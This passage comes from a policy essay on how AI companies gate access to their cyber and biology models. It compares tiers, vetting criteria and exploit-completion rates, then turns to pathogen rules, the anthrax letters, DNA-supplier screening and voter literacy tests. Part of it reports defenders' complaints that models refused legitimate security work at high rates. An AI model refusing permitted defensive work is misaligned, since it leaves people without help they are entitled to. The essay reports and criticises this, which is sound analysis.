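Organisations that already have an exemption from data retention for Fable or Mythos can use the programme internally without Anthropic keeping their data. Anthropic also plans a system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, that will let eligible organisations keep the records in cloud storage they control. Only exempt organisations can currently use the programme on Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that offers models from several companies, because Bedrock doesn't support human review of flagged activity. Anthropic doesn't publish a list of exempt customers,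 but few are likely to be freelancers, so freelancers, who have the least bargaining power, probably accept the most monitoring.

OpenAI warned in April that it might also restrict zero data retention for its more permissive models. It was most concerned about customers who reach the models through another company's platform, where it may not be able to see who the user is or what the request is for.

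### From Trusted Access for Cyber to GPT-6 Cyber

The first version of OpenAI's programme, in February 2026, had two levels. Individuals who verified their identity met fewer obstacles on security tasks. Simon Willison's link blog (2026) notes that verification required a photo of a government-issued ID, which a company called Persona processed. Researchers and teams who needed more permissive models could express interest in an invitation-only programme.

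In April the company added higher tiers and GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model trained to refuse less and to analyse compiled software without the source code. It offered the model first to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) announced a successor in May, again as a limited preview. That month OpenAI also introduced Daybreak, its wider programme for defenders, and gave it two access tiers in August.

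Daybreak Blue gives approved users OpenAI's general models without the external safeguards that screen requests. It suits work such as code review, malware analysis and incident response. The model itself still refuses many offensive requests, because OpenAI trained it to. Daybreak Red offers separate models with different training. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) compares them on advanced requests, such as chaining exploits together or bypassing a login:

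| Model and access | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

The scores show that someone who needs to develop exploits gains almost nothing from Blue. They don't measure how much it helps an analyst reverse-engineer malware, because these requests are harder to justify than most defensive work. Like Blue, Anthropic's Defense Access blocked most offensive work, although the two companies used different tests.

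By September, 2,000 organisations and workspaces had approval for Daybreak. Some of them got the general-purpose GPT-6 Astra a few days before paying customers (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). On 5 November OpenAI released *GPT‑6 Cyber*, a version trained to find and confirm exploitable flaws. It wrote working exploits for 948 Linux vulnerabilities, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol using the same tools (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical*, 2026). OpenAI first gave it to a select group of Daybreak Red customers and promised the rest access later. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, attributes the small initial group to fears of misuse.

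OpenAI has also tried to reach defenders who can't afford its models. In September it committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support. Priority goes to water and electricity suppliers, state and local governments, smaller banks, non-profits and maintainers of open-source software (code that anyone may use and change). Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* points out that the money is credit for OpenAI's own products, and that the company wants recipients to use the credit within six months. The credit may help a small water company a great deal, and may also bring OpenAI a long-term customer.

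Anthropic's help for poorer defenders relies less on applications for direct access. The company launched a free service in October that regularly scans open-source projects with its strongest models, and a separate programme that sends engineers to operators of critical infrastructure (Anthropic, 2026). Volunteer maintainers who use the scanner get the findings without having to qualify as penetration testers.

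### Whether OpenAI's criteria prevent arbitrary decisions

OpenAI promised objective criteria in April, saying it wanted to avoid "arbitrarily deciding who gets access for legitimate use". Parts of its programme meet that standard. An identity check gives the same result whoever runs it. The admission rule for governments is also clear, since OpenAI has promised Daybreak Blue to every verified government entity, at half the usual price.

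The standard for admission to Daybreak Red is much less clear. When OpenAI launched the tier, it listed identity verification, account security, monitoring, approved-use restrictions and legal attestations as controls. Most of these govern what happens after admission. The announcement doesn't specify which certificates, employers or past work would satisfy a reviewer. It offers both tiers to approved individuals and organisations, but in September OpenAI described Red as giving access to "approved organizations". That might be loose wording or a change of policy that could exclude freelance researchers.

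OpenAI selected the first users of GPT-6 Cyber from customers it had already approved for Red. Caution may justify a small first group, but OpenAI said in April that it did not want to make this kind of central decision.

Anthropic claims more discretion than OpenAI but gives applicants a better idea of what to prepare. A testing firm can look up its situation and see that one recent CVE credit is acceptable evidence. Published criteria can still be arbitrary. If a small firm has no stronger proof, Anthropic asks for at least two certified testers and does not explain why one would be too few. Whoever designs a gate has to make each criterion predictable and be able to explain what risk it reduces.

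### A bank, a small firm and a bug hunter apply

A large bank might apply to Anthropic for Red Team Access so that its red team, which attacks the bank's own systems with permission, can use a model. Its annual report or a security certificate can show that it has a security programme, and it probably employs someone with an OSCP. The bank names the team's lead and approximate size, and confirms that someone with authority approves every test. If it counts as critical infrastructure, it also supplies its listing in a sector registry. It can use Defense Access while it waits.

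Only people on the named team can join, and every administrator of the bank's account counts towards the limit of 75 users in Anthropic's developer console. If the bank exceeds that limit, all its workspaces lose access until it is back to 75 or fewer. Outside testers must apply through their own firm. To attack the systems that transfer money between banks, the team would need Specialized Access, and running critical infrastructure is not enough to qualify. The team would have to show what the Red Team tier prevents it from doing, then wait, with no target date, for a joint review with the US government.

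The bank has a good chance of getting Daybreak Red from OpenAI, which listed US Bank among the early participants in Trusted Access. The bank may still have to wait for GPT-6 Cyber if it isn't in the first group.

Suppose two partners run a firm that tests other companies' security. One holds an OSCP, and the other learned on the job. Because the firm has no accreditation, Anthropic asks for a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, a recent report or client reference, and two certified testers. The firm fails the last requirement because only one partner is certified. A recent CVE credit in the firm's name would let it apply as an established firm, without meeting any of those four requirements, but a credit in one partner's name wouldn't. The firm also needs background checks and controls on devices and network traffic that a larger company would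 already have.

A security firm admitted to Anthropic's programme still can't use the model for its main business, because testing a client's systems counts as external use. The firm needs a separate approval for each service it sells, with a target of about a week, and clients may receive only finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed. Anthropic can remove a firm that starts before it has this approval. The two reviews take three weeks in total even when both are on time, a noticeable part of a lead over open models that may last only a few months.

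OpenAI's published terms set no minimum firm size or number of certificates for Daybreak Red. The firm might therefore find it easier to get in, but it has less guidance for preparing its application. If it gets only Blue, it can use the model for code review but will have to write most of its exploits without the model's help.

The third applicant is a self-taught bug hunter. Several companies have paid her for reporting flaws, but they run private programmes and publish nothing about her work. As an individual, she can apply to Anthropic only for Defense Access. She must provide a photo ID, a description of what she does, and possibly a live selfie. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) reported at the launch that individual researchers needed a record of reported vulnerabilities. The current rules list no such requirement for this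 tier, so she may get access within two days. If a reviewer does ask for proof, she will have trouble providing it, because Anthropic wants links that anyone can open, including bug bounty profiles, and her best evidence is payment records.

Once admitted, she can use the model to confirm that a flaw is real. She can't use it to develop exploits, which requires Red Team Access, although a company may want a working demonstration before it pays. That tier doesn't admit individuals, however skilled. If she registered a business, she would have to wait a year and find a second tester, with certificates for both, or earn a CVE credit in the business's name.

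Her payouts are arguably better evidence of competence than an exam, because a company with a real product judged each flaw worth paying for. They don't prove good intent, since she could report some flaws and sell others. Anthropic doesn't explain why it excludes individuals, but an organisation can supervise its staff and has more to lose. This didn't stop Goldberg and Martin, who both worked for established security companies when they carried out the BlackCat attacks.

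At OpenAI she would verify her identity and buy a hardware security key, a small device that confirms her login. The company has required one for individual Daybreak accounts since September. She would have a reasonable chance of getting Blue, but her chance of getting Red depends on whether OpenAI still admits individuals to it.

### What independent researchers complained about

The most common complaint was that the models refused legitimate work. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders faced high refusal rates across the leading models. Approval did not always solve this, since GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model for vetted users, failed to complete more than four in ten of the advanced requests in OpenAI's test. OpenAI linked the higher completion rate of GPT-5.6-Cyber to feedback from researchers who kept running into refusals, the clearest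 case of a complaint leading to a change. Anthropic still tells approved members to expect some mistaken blocks.

Others objected to the checks themselves. The essay *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions on Violative Cyber Content* compares the CVP to the identity rules for bank accounts and observes that offensive research can no longer come from an anonymous account. Some people in the field work under pseudonyms, partly because companies have threatened researchers who reported embarrassing flaws. Anthropic and OpenAI have both tightened account security rather than move towards anonymous access, and from 15 December Anthropic will require stronger login protection even for Defense Access.

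Willison, an independent developer, found it hard to tell from OpenAI's April announcement what was on offer, and had missed the February launch. When announcements are unclear or go unnoticed, a programme meant to include small defenders loses some of them before it can assess them.

The October reform gave individuals their first published route to Mythos. The complaints probably had little to do with it, since Anthropic had announced in June that it intended to extend Mythos-class capabilities through the CVP. Individuals who join now get a stronger model than earlier members did, but they may do less with it. The old programme had a single level, and its approval email listed basic penetration testing and red teaming among the unlocked uses. For the newer models, those uses belong to a tier that individuals cannot enter. Existing members keep their old terms on the models they already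 use.

### Who got in first, and what they gained

In Glasswing's first months, access went mostly to large technology companies. Established vendors also got early access at OpenAI. The Hacker News (2026) lists Accenture, Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks among the first customers for GPT-5.6-Cyber. Anthropic is now moving existing Glasswing members into Specialized Access without a new review for current models, while newcomers to that tier must go through the joint review with the government.

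Anthropic's survey of some early Glasswing partners counted at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. The number repaired is much less certain, because fewer than half of the surveyed partners disclosed a figure. Todd cites a separate analysis of Anthropic's own disclosures by Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck. Of 26,153 findings, 2,736 had been added to Anthropic's public ledger and only 202 were marked "fixed". The two sets of data don't cover the same flaws, so they can't be used to calculate a repair rate for Glasswing. Where partners did repair their products, their customers became safer too, which was the main argument for admitting such companies first.

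The commercial advantage is harder to measure. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that security companies, which used to compete on talent, data and infrastructure, now also compete on access to models. There is some support for this in OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.6-Cyber, where the chief technology officer of SpecterOps, an early user, said the model needed less than a day for work that earlier ones had failed to finish over several weeks of on-and-off attempts. This is a customer's testimonial in a supplier's publicity, but if it were even roughly typical, a rival without access would have reason to worry. Escape and Cycode, which sell security tools, advertised their admission to Anthropic's programme, so they evidently expect buyers to care about it.

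The early partners also had a head start in selling products. In August Anthropic was already helping security companies build Mythos 5 into their tools, and OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes a similar partner programme. A company that joined the CVP in October could apply to use Claude in a service run by its own staff, but could only register its interest in selling a product built on the model. Anthropic has since begun to accept applications for products, provided they are for defensive work and customers can neither direct the model nor see its raw output.

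## Admitting biologists: trusted access, managed access and pathogen rules

A self-taught bug hunter can get into the lowest tier of Anthropic's cyber programme with a photo ID and a description of her work. OpenAI's biology programmes admit only organisations, laboratories and research teams, so a biologist working alone has no similar route. Most proposals for gating biological AI also start from the applicant's institution, as do the American rules on handling dangerous pathogens, which have more than twenty years of results.

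### OpenAI's four programmes

| Programme | Who may apply | What approval unlocks |
|---|---|---|
| Life Science Research Special Access Program | Select institutions with a service agreement | More detailed answers on dual-use topics |
| Trusted Access for Biology Research | Organisations | OpenAI's general models for approved biology work |
| GPT-Rosalind | Organisations with an Enterprise or Business agreement; laboratories at US universities | Specialised biology models, in two tiers |
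| Rosalind Biodefense | Academic, non-profit and government-affiliated teams; small and medium-sized companies | Free use of GPT-Rosalind for defensive projects |

According to OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, an institution asks its account representative for an application to the special access programme, which has no public form. OpenAI then considers the institution's biosafety and security controls and the intended use. Approved customers still can't get answers associated with weaponisation.

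The second programme does have a form, OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*. Applicants must prove their identity, their affiliation and their authority to apply. The research must also fit the institution's mission, so a software company, for example, would struggle to justify modifying a virus. The form also covers channels for reporting misconduct, controls against insider threats, and a named person who watches for them. The customer must report suspected misuse within 24 hours. It must also cover other people's losses if its use breaks the terms, unless it is a government body that can't legally agree to do so. OpenAI may suspend access in its "sole discretion", without a refund.

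GPT-Rosalind depends far more on vetting. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) covered its debut in April, and a stronger version followed in June. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) explains that the company trained the June version not to refuse sophisticated biology questions and relied on controlled access as "the primary safeguard". The model would still refuse malicious requests for meaningful help building a biological weapon. But OpenAI did not run the automated monitors it uses on its public models to block unsafe answers in real time. If the vetting admitted the wrong person, the remaining protections were the model's refusals and a review that might come after the person had the answer.

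Approved users mostly gain permission. A vaccine developer, for example, would probably notice the missing refusals more than the extra knowledge. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-Rosalind-5.5 solved 53.3% of a set of laboratory troubleshooting problems, compared with 44.1% for the general GPT-5.5. On virology troubleshooting, it did slightly worse than GPT-5.5, at 51.2% against 53.7%. OpenAI had not specifically trained GPT-Rosalind-5.5 on virology.

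OpenAI's application form, *Request access*, requires an organisation to show that its research has a clear public benefit, that someone is accountable for safety, and that only people with an approved need will use the model. It also requires a government ID check. For applicants outside government, OpenAI verifies the business and runs compliance checks.

OpenAI now has two access tiers. *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes Discovery, for everyday tasks such as analysing data and planning experiments, and Research, for work at the frontier. Discovery users get stricter monitoring and need a further review to move up to Research. Only a limited set of Research organisations can use the newest model, GPT-6 Rosalind Research.

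The Biodefense programme, which OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* announced in May, works more like a research grant. Applicants describe their project, team, budget and how they will share the results. One early participant, Fourth Eon Biosecurity, builds systems that check DNA orders for danger. OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program* says unsuccessful applicants won't get detailed feedback, though they may revise and resubmit. That is tolerable for a grant, since funders often refuse good projects, but it is harder to defend if the programme is a small team's only realistic way to get access to the model. Without feedback, the team can't tell whether OpenAI disliked the idea or distrusted the people.

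### Limits by country and kind of institution

At launch, OpenAI restricted GPT-Rosalind to enterprise customers in the United States. eWeek's *GPT-Rosalind* lists Amgen, Moderna and Novo Nordisk among the organisations in the rollout. The preview opened to eligible organisations worldwide in June, according to *OpenAI updates GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* (Tarre, 2026). The formal national limit on companies had therefore lasted about two months. The model left preview in September, according to an update to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Rosalind-5.5* (2026).

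OpenAI's *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs* introduced sponsored access in October, but only laboratories at US universities can apply. The head of the laboratory or a designated lead applies, and approval doesn't extend to other departments. A laboratory in Kenya or Portugal needs an institutional agreement with OpenAI or a project that suits the Biodefense programme. OpenAI presumably finds American universities easier to verify, but a university's country is weak evidence of whether a particular laboratory is safe.

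The separate government pathway serves selected US agencies and allied partners with approved health or biodefence missions. OpenAI also extended access to the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), an international vaccine funder. Approved GPT-Rosalind customers may not offer the model to outsiders through their own products or services.

### What Anthropic and Google offer

Anthropic planned its separate verification programme for life scientists so that approval in biology would not unlock cybersecurity work.

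Google DeepMind sorts users of AlphaFold 3, its model for predicting protein structures, by whether their work is commercial. Anyone can use a version online, while people with an academic or other non-commercial affiliation can download the weights, according to Carter and Butchello. A pharmaceutical company with excellent security therefore gets less access than a university laboratory with poor security. This is a sensible way to protect a commercial asset but a weak test of who might misuse the model. Carter and Butchello note that companies often weigh security and commercial interests together when deciding on access. As a result, outsiders can't tell which of the two a given restriction serves.

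### NTI's managed access framework

Carter and Butchello's framework for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) grades specialised biological tools by risk and sets looser access requirements for using a tool online than for downloading it.

| Risk level | Example of a tool | Who may download the full model | Who may use it online |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether proteins will interact | Anyone | Anyone |
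| 2, low | General model of protein or genome sequences, not validated by experiment | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Designs variants of a common gene-therapy virus that evade immunity | Legitimate users with a reason to use the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4, high | Trained on dangerous pathogens' genomes and validated with new experiments | Legitimate users with a specific project that needs the tool | Legitimate users with a reason to use the tool |

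The last two columns differ because online access is easier to control than downloaded weights. A host can watch how people use an online tool, question anyone who makes unusual requests and end their access. Someone who downloads the weights can remove the safeguards and pass the model on, and the developer can't recall it. Online access is safer and may also reach more people, because it helps scientists who lack the computers or programming skill to run the model themselves.

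A tool moves up the scale if it draws on new experimental data, produces working designs unlike anything in nature, or applies across many organisms. Placing a tool on the scale is still difficult. Carter and Butchello think biosecurity experts should ideally assess each tool, but many developers don't have access to such experts. Most of the developers they interviewed had decided case by case, with little guidance.

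Applicants face additional checks as the risk rises. At the first step, a developer confirms the applicant's email address or phone number and looks for a link to an institution or group with a legitimate interest in biological tools. At the next step, a reviewer verifies the applicant's identity by a call or an official document and looks for publications, conference talks or an employer with a relevant mission. The highest step adds evidence of the project itself. Applicants who lack the usual evidence may offer a reasonable explanation instead, which Carter and Butchello leave the reviewer to judge in good faith.

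Vetting users takes money and staff, which university developers often lack. One small foundation in the case studies avoided this problem by working mostly with people it already knew. That is cheap and probably quite safe, but it keeps out strangers. Carter and Butchello would prefer shared platforms that vet users for many tools, with funders helping to pay.

### Know Your Scientist

In the first tier of the scheme by Feldman and colleagues, the applicant's university, hospital, company or government laboratory vouches for her and for the proposed use. To decide which institutions to trust, the company hosting the tool might ask whether each has a biosafety committee, federal research funding that comes with oversight, a clean compliance record, or an existing relationship with the host. The host would limit more dangerous tools to more trusted institutions.

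The host also refuses anyone convicted of a biological weapons offence or on certain US government lists, including those of sanctioned people, terrorist organisations and foreign entities under export restrictions. Feldman and colleagues prefer such lists to subjective judgements of character. Two reviewers using the lists will get the same answer, but the export list includes several Chinese universities, so a student at one of them would fail regardless of her own record.

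In the second tier, software compares the tool's outputs with known pathogens and hazardous functions. If an output looks dangerous and the user's declared purpose doesn't explain it, the host can freeze the output until a person has reviewed it. The third tier looks for patterns over months, such as repeated flagged outputs or use that drifts away from the stated project. These signals accumulate, and no single event triggers a review. Once they cross a threshold, a human must decide whether to suspend the user.

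An institution can sponsor an outsider, such as an independent researcher or visiting scholar. It then vets and supervises that person, and any misuse counts against the sponsor. Feldman and colleagues treat a refusal to sponsor someone as a further sign of risk. That inference is doubtful, because a university that bears the consequences of misuse and gains nothing from the sponsorship has good reason to refuse even an outsider who poses no risk.

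Companies could start the scheme through their terms of service, without a new law. Its weak points are insiders who misuse tools slowly and carefully, states that can set up front institutions, and models that anyone can download. Feldman and colleagues leave review times and appeals to whoever adopts the scheme.

### Five levels for pathogen data

In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) propose controlling access at an earlier stage, to the data used to train biological models. There is some evidence that this would work. Two large biology models, ESM3 and Evo 2, did noticeably worse on viral tasks after their developers left certain viral data out of training. When members of Bloomfield's team trained Evo 2 further on viruses that infect humans, it recovered some of that ability, so people who have the data can partly undo the developer's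 precaution.

The proposal sorts data into five Biosecurity Data Levels, according to what a model could learn from it:

| Level | What a model could learn | Condition of access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing of particular concern; covers nearly all biological data | None |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access |
| 2 | How viruses with pandemic potential in animals cross between species or escape detection | Accredited identity |
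| 3 | What makes human viruses spread, cause severe disease or resist treatment | Approval of the particular use |
| 4 | What makes variants of potential pandemic viruses worse than the known natural forms | Pre-screening |

From level 1 upwards, the data's owner would log access and look for anomalies. At the top two levels, scientists would work inside a trusted research environment, a secure computing system where they run their own code on data they can't take away, and someone checks the results before release. English and Welsh health researchers already use patient records this way, though not for large-scale AI training. The proposed controls at these levels are intrusive, including software from level 3 that learns each user's typing and cursor movements over months of tracking, and facial recognition at level 4.

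Bloomfield and colleagues would apply the levels only to new data and lift them for a pathogen causing a serious outbreak. They present the categories as hypotheses. In particular, they assume that models need experimental data on what viruses do, although some models can already predict from a virus's genetic sequence alone how well it will thrive.

Their plan for managing access is more developed than those in the other two proposals. An independent Pathogen Data Board would write technical rules that leave little to local opinion and bind private companies as well as scientists with government grants. Applicants would get a guaranteed deadline and an appeal to a neutral body. The plan responds to complaints about the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), whose committees control access to human genetic data. Scientists said the committees took months, gave obscure or arbitrary decisions,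 and sometimes seemed to be blocking lines of research they disliked. Appeals were difficult or impossible.

### A virologist at an institute nobody has heard of

Suppose a virologist at a three-year-old institute in Ghana is working on a vaccine for Lassa fever, a viral disease found in West Africa. OpenAI's academic plan is closed to her. Her institute could buy a business agreement and apply for GPT-Rosalind, but with ten staff it may not have the security controls or anyone free to oversee them. The Biodefense programme suits her better, since it is free, open worldwide and its focus includes medical countermeasures. If OpenAI turns her down, she will learn little about why.

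Under NTI's framework, she could show a reviewer the institute's website, join a video call and point to a conference talk. She could also respond to any doubts the reviewer had. This is the most accommodating of the three proposals, though it depends on the reviewer being willing to listen.

Under Know Your Scientist, the host first decides whether it trusts her institute. The institute has no American grants, a short compliance record and no history with the host. An established university could sponsor her if she knows someone there. Her access would then depend on staying on good terms with people who may also compete with her for grants and publications.

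Under the data levels, she could use most biological data without any check. She would need accreditation for restricted data. The trusted research environment would suit a small laboratory if Congress paid for a shared platform, as Bloomfield and colleagues propose. She would have a deadline and a right of appeal. But the design is built around American institutions, and nothing yet guarantees that an American board would approve a Ghanaian institute as readily as a laboratory in Maryland.

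A retired virologist with no employer would find all of this harder. NTI's framework accepts membership of a relevant group, and Know Your Scientist would have her look for a sponsor. One of Carter and Butchello's interviewees also said some scientists may hesitate to identify themselves because their research interests could expose them to funding cuts or intimidation. Other interviewees thought foreign scientists might avoid a platform run by the US government.

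### The American rules on dangerous pathogens

In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an American microbiologist with white supremacist ties, ordered plague bacteria by post from a commercial collection, using the letterhead of a laboratory he had invented. The first select agent rules followed, and mainly controlled transfers between laboratories. After the attacks of 2001, the USA PATRIOT Act and the Bioterrorism Preparedness Act of 2002 extended control to the people who handle the pathogens.

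Select agents are the pathogens and toxins that the government considers most dangerous to people, animals or crops. An institution that wants to keep them must register with one of two federal agencies, appoint a responsible official, secure its laboratories and accept inspections. Everyone with access needs a security risk assessment, in which the FBI checks criminal, immigration and terrorism records. The government decides whom to exclude while the institution controls day-to-day access, and Feldman and colleagues cite this division of labour as a precedent.

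The law bars several categories of person outright:

- people under indictment for, or convicted of, a crime that carries more than a year in prison
- fugitives and unlawful drug users
- people in the country illegally
- nationals of states that the US government lists as sponsors of terrorism, unless they are permanent residents
- people whom an authority has committed to a mental institution or found mentally incompetent
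- people with a dishonourable discharge from the armed forces

The government may also refuse anyone it reasonably suspects of terrorism or of acting for a foreign power. Most of the fixed categories leave officials little room for prejudice because they can be checked against records, but they are crude. They exclude an experienced microbiologist with an old fraud conviction, and an Iranian postdoctoral researcher on a visa, even though an Iranian colleague with a green card may be approved.

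Many scientists feared the rules would drive people out of the field. Dias and colleagues tested this in *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act on select agent research in the United States* (2010), using published papers on anthrax bacteria and the Ebola virus. They compared the years before and after 2002, using research on *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium the rules didn't cover, as a control. After 2002, more scientists were publishing in the field, more organisations were collaborating, and research had not concentrated in a few gatekeeper institutions. Collaboration with foreign scientists grew for Ebola but shrank for anthrax work that didn't involve live, virulent bacteria.

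Two results were worse. Authors left and entered select agent research at a higher rate than before, which did not happen in the control. The number of papers per million dollars of funding also fell to between a half and a fifth of its earlier level. The rules can't explain all of that fall, because biodefence budgets rose steeply in the same years, and money spent on new buildings or on training newcomers produces few papers at first. Still, the study suggests that someone designing a gate should look at the cost of each project as well as the number of people who drop out, since generous funding may have hidden a burden that would have driven scientists away from a poorer field.

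### The anthrax letters and the cleared insider

In September and October 2001, someone mailed anthrax spores to news organisations and two US senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who had worked on anthrax vaccines for many years at the US Army's infectious disease institute in Maryland. Ivins killed himself in July 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, so the case never went to trial.

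Doubts about the finding remain. The FBI had traced the spores to a flask that Ivins was responsible for, but a National Research Council committee reported in 2011 that the genetic results were consistent with that source and that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from. In 2014 the Government Accountability Office found weaknesses in how the FBI had validated its genetic tests and measured their uncertainty. Some former colleagues doubted that Ivins could have prepared the spores unnoticed. Investigators had also spent years pursuing another scientist, Steven Hatfill, whom the government eventually cleared and compensated.

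If the FBI was right about Ivins, the most lethal biological attack in modern American history came from someone who would have passed almost any test of affiliation and competence. The case exposed a failure of vetting even if the FBI was wrong. A panel of psychiatrists and other experts reviewed Ivins's medical records and concluded that his history should have disqualified him from a clearance and that the Army could have discovered it. The panel accepted the FBI's view that he was guilty, but this finding doesn't depend on his guilt.

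The present assessments did not exist in 2001, and they might not have stopped the anthrax letters if they had. The mental health category bars people who have been committed or formally found incompetent, but not a scientist who seeks treatment voluntarily, as Ivins had. Since 2012, institutions holding the most dangerous agents have had to assess each person's suitability before granting access, monitor them afterwards, and provide ways for colleagues to report concerns. This gives the job to the institutions, which have the relevant knowledge, but it may also discourage people from seeking treatment or admitting to difficulties.

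### What tests of DNA suppliers found

Companies that synthesise DNA to order turn digital designs into physical material. A 2024 federal framework sets out two checks for them: comparing the order with known dangerous sequences and verifying the customer. For a harmless sequence, an institutional affiliation is usually enough. For a sequence resembling a pathogen's, suppliers often ask for proof that the institution is legitimate and a biosafety officer's signature. Carter and Butchello note that this is more than they themselves would ask of users of the riskiest AI tools. An AI tool supplies only a design, so its user must still pass a DNA supplier's checks.

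That second barrier has failed in tests. In 2006 a journalist at the *Guardian* bought a short, harmless piece of smallpox DNA and had it delivered to a house in London. Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt of MIT reported in 2024 that, in a larger test the FBI had approved, 36 of 38 suppliers shipped them fragments of the 1918 influenza virus. They had asked for delivery to a biosecurity organisation that did no laboratory work.

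The MIT study tested sequence and customer screening together, so it can't show how often customer checks alone fail. In the suppliers' defence, the buyers were genuine researchers, and a company that looked them up would have found a respectable organisation. But it would also have found that the organisation had no laboratory in which to use the order. A supplier that asks only whether the customer belongs to a real institution would approve the sale. OpenAI's requirement that research fit the institution's mission is better in this respect, provided that someone checks the fit.

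### Whether an institution's name is evidence of trustworthiness

Feldman and colleagues defend affiliation partly on practical grounds. A protein design has little effect until someone makes and tests it, which usually requires an institution or a formal collaboration. They see little reason for people outside institutions to have independent access to tools that could design a pandemic agent, just as such people should not work unsupervised with live ones. This argument is persuasive for the most dangerous tools, but much less so for a general model that helps with literature, statistics and experimental planning, which a retired scientist or a two-person company could use without touching a pathogen.

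Opponents can point out that affiliation misleads in two ways. It can be faked. Harris did this on paper, and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo used real companies to buy chemicals for making sarin. It can also be genuine but irrelevant to the person's intentions, as in the FBI's account of Ivins. An affiliation requirement does reliably exclude people at new or poor institutions, but nobody has shown that they are more dangerous.

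The reply is that affiliation is meant to give the gatekeeper somebody to hold responsible, not to reveal intentions. Texas A&M University is a useful test of this argument. In 2006 one of its researchers caught brucellosis, a bacterial infection, from select agent work, and the university did not report it as the rules required. The government suspended all select agent research there in 2007, and the university later paid a $1 million fine. So institutions can be punished severely enough for others to notice.

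The same case shows the limits of relying on them. The university had a reason to keep quiet, because reporting the infection would have invited scrutiny. The facts came out only after a watchdog group requested its records. The suspension also stopped the work of scientists who had done nothing wrong. A small institute with a single research programme might not survive such a penalty. If hosts shared their exclusion lists, as Feldman and colleagues want, every innocent scientist at a suspended university could lose access to several tools at once.

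Someone other than an employer can hold users accountable. Carter and Butchello suggest that a platform could rely on a common funder or a research collaboration to establish that its users are legitimate, and CEPI has committed to a platform with broad, equitable access to its tools. A funder already knows the project, can ask for reports and can stop paying. For the virologist in Ghana, a grant from CEPI might then count for as much as a post at a famous university, and the gatekeeper would learn more from it about her plans.

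## Writing the admission test: what voter literacy tests show

Carter and Butchello would let a biologist who lacks the usual evidence offer a reasonable explanation instead, and would trust a reviewer to judge it in good faith. For 75 years, voter registrars in much of the American South had a similar power. The law required applicants to give a "reasonable interpretation" of a passage from the constitution, and the registrar decided what was reasonable. Registrars enrolled white people who could barely write and rejected Black people with master's degrees, even though the laws applied to everyone on paper.

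### What the laws required

The Fifteenth Amendment of 1870 barred states from denying anyone the vote because of race, so Southern politicians who wanted to exclude Black men needed a rule that didn't mention it. Mississippi adopted a literacy test in its 1890 constitution, and six other states followed. Chief Justice Earl Warren explained why literacy suited the purpose in his 1966 opinion in *South Carolina v. Katzenbach* (reproduced on FindLaw). In 1890, more than two-thirds of Black adults in each of these states were illiterate, compared with less than a quarter of white adults. Before the Civil War, most slave states had made it a crime to teach Black people to read. Even a fairly administered reading test would therefore have excluded Black voters at a much higher rate than white voters.

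A literacy test would also have excluded many white men, so the states added exemptions for them. Under an understanding clause, a man who couldn't read could still qualify if he understood or interpreted a passage that the registrar read aloud. Louisiana's grandfather clause of 1898 exempted anyone who had been entitled to vote before 1867, along with his sons and grandsons. That cutoff fell before Black men in Louisiana first got the vote, in 1868. Senator Ben Tillman drew laughter from the delegates at South Carolina's constitutional convention in 1895 when he said there was nothing fraudulent about its understanding clause, which was "just simply showing partiality, perhaps".

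Some states later turned the exemption into an additional requirement. By 1959, when Justice William O. Douglas surveyed the state laws in an opinion, Mississippi required applicants to read and write a section of its constitution, interpret it, and show that they understood the duties of citizenship. Georgia let people who failed its reading test register if they had good character and could answer 20 of 30 questions printed in the statute, including how a county could move its seat. Anyone could prepare for those questions, but knowing the answers had little to do with being able to choose a governor.

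Some applicants also needed a registered voter to vouch that they were qualified. Warren noted that this was virtually impossible for Black applicants in places where almost no Black people were registered. Any admission system that relies on sponsors has this weakness, because people who have already been admitted are likely to know others like themselves.

### How the same rule gave two results

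Suppose a white farmer and a Black schoolteacher apply to the same registrar in 1960. The registrar makes a series of decisions about each of them. Federal courts found unequal treatment of Black and white applicants at every step of this process.

Registrars decided who had to take the test, and they often excused white applicants. They also chose the passages for the applicants they tested. In Panola County, Mississippi, the registrar had Black applicants interpret a provision about the interest rate on the Chickasaw School Fund.

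The official giving the test can also choose whom to help. An Alabama registrar filled in the entire form for a white man who had never completed the first grade, while Black applicants typically had to complete it without help and without a single mistake.

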